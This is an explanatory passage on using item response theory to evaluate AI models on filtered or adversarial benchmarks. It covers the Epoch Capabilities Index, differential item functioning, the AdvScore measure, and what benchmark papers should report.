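Item response theory (IRT) uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each item is and how able each model is. Truong and colleagues used its simplest version to look for faulty items. A common extension adds a discrimination parameter, a, for how strongly success on an item depends on ability:

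P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a = 1 and the model's ability is two units above the item's difficulty, its chance is 88%. Researchers estimate the values that best fit all the answers. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so they can choose any zero point.

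This can link a hard subset to the full pool. In the example above, suppose a = 1, the failed items all have a difficulty of 2, and the others all have a difficulty of −3. A model that gets 40% of the failed items right has an ability of 2 + ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about 1.6. The formula predicts that it would get 99% of the others right, so evaluators could estimate its pool accuracy as 93.1% without running it on the easy items.

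*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the item parameters from all items, then measures each model's ability using only the items that at least one of the three strongest reference models missed. The item parameters stay fixed, so the abilities remain on the same scale as the full set.

The method still needs other models' answers to the easy items to estimate how difficult those items are. It also predicts a model's accuracy but not its stated confidence, so it can't show how overconfident the model is on the pool.

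The prediction could also be wrong for a model with an unusual weakness on easy items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, repeating the test can't reveal a change confined to that range. A filtered benchmark may have such a gap where the easy items used to be, so a new model could get worse at easy tasks without its score falling.

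Sun and colleagues also give a limit on how much the gap between two models on a benchmark can differ from their gap on the target tasks. They place difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the difference is at most L × W, where W is the average distance the items' difficulties would have to move to match the target tasks. If L is 0.5 and W is 0.4, the two gaps could differ by up to 20 points, so a model that leads by more than 20 points on the target tasks would also lead on the benchmark. The limit assumes that difficulty is the only relevant difference between the benchmark and the target tasks.

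### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In the formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they haven't been run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks.

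In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has 1.77, on a scale where zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, itself an adversarially filtered benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, their expected scores would be 88% and 33%. The published index uses a different scale, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on it.

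If filtering makes a benchmark harder for every model, the index can give that benchmark a higher difficulty, so a low score on it doesn't count as low capability. This makes the index a better guide to general progress than the raw score on any one filtered benchmark.

The formula can't correct for items chosen because one model missed them. In the earlier example, models A and B each answered 80% of a pool correctly, but on the items A had missed, A scored 0% and B scored 80%. Their ability on the pool is equal, so the formula gives them the same chance of answering any item correctly, and no choice of difficulty can fit both scores. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes as an item working differently for different groups for reasons other than their ability.

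If researchers fitted an IRT model only to the items A missed, B would appear far more capable than A. With results from the whole pool and many other models, they could see that A does unexpectedly badly on those items. Epoch's method uses average benchmark scores, so researchers can't use it to make this check. Screening benchmarks against a model would lower that model's estimated capability and could make later progress look faster than it was. The effect should be small if the model has many other scores, but it could grow if several builders screened against the same model.

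Even ordinary benchmarks don't fit the assumption perfectly. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favoured some model families over others of similar ability. They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the least favouritism, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of the model pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places. That was 17–29 percentage points more than with random halves. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed no such excess.

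Ho and colleagues describe other limits. Their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. A single number also can't show specialisation. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Nor does a score on the index translate directly into performance on ordinary work. To predict how many of a pharmacy's questions a model would answer correctly, we would first have to measure how difficult those questions are.

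### Check that people can solve the items

Models can fail a question because it is difficult or because it is badly written. The share of people who answer correctly doesn't always distinguish the two. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) compares "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard, with "What is a capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the country or the US state. Both questions might have the same success rate, but more knowledgeable people should do better only on the first.

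Their group at the University of Maryland developed a measure called AdvScore for how adversarial a set of questions is.

1. They give the same questions to people and models, then fit the two-parameter IRT formula to all the answers.
2. They take the average skill of the above-average people and of the above-average models. The margin μ is the first group's predicted chance of answering a question correctly minus the second's.
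3. They calculate δ, which measures how much the predicted chances differ among the most skilled people. They treat a large difference as a sign of ambiguity.
4. They calculate κ, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the question becomes better at separating high skill from low skill.

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

A dataset's score is the average over its questions. The researchers compared their new dataset, AdvQA, with three existing ones. Trivia writers produced 399 questions for AdvQA using live feedback from models, and editors and expert players removed the poor ones, leaving 182. AdvQA scored 0.31, and TrickMe, an older trivia set, scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means skilled models did better than skilled people on questions meant to be adversarial. The models date from 2020 to 2024, and current ones would probably lower all four scores.

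AdvScore is more useful for whole datasets than for single questions. Its formula gives each question one difficulty for both people and models. If the skilled people have a higher average skill than the skilled models, their predicted chance of answering correctly will be higher on every question where skill helps. The margin between the two groups therefore has the same sign throughout the dataset, and it was positive for every question in AdvQA. AdvScore can't identify the few questions on which the group that usually does worse does better.

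*Position* (2025) argues that comparing two populations is valid only if the test measures the same thing in both. Adversarial datasets are likely to violate this condition when used to compare people and models, because their builders look for questions that people find easy and models find hard.

The ambiguity discount is also less direct than it seems. If skill makes no difference to a question, the formula predicts the same chance for everyone, so δ is zero and there is no discount. The question still scores low, but only because its margin is also zero.

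Sung and colleagues acknowledge that AdvScore requires expert participants and ignores models' confidence. Because it ignores confidence, it can't show whether a benchmark distorts calibration. Questions also aren't typical just because people can answer them. To estimate the gap between people and models across the pool, builders would need to test people on the random sample of rejected items too.

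Item response theory can help people decide which items to check first. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use results from 114 models to look for items on which stronger models do worse. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys, judging by reference labels that GPT-5.4 produced from several models' opinions. This method can't flag items that every model fails, so people would have to check many items directly on a strictly filtered benchmark.

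### What a benchmark paper should report

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark scores should come with the individual results behind them, and shows that this is practical with a collection of more than 10.7 million responses. For a filtered benchmark, the most useful details are:

- the tasks the benchmark is meant to represent, and where the pool came from
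- the number of items at each stage, and the exact rule for keeping or rejecting them
- the version, settings and number of attempts for each screening model, with its result on every item, including the rejected ones
- each tested model's accuracy and mean confidence on the hard items and on a random sample of the rejected items, with the weighted results and their standard errors
- which tested models took part in the screening or are closely related to those that did
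- how well people did on both sets, who they were and what help they had
- the estimated share of wrong or ambiguous items among those that remain
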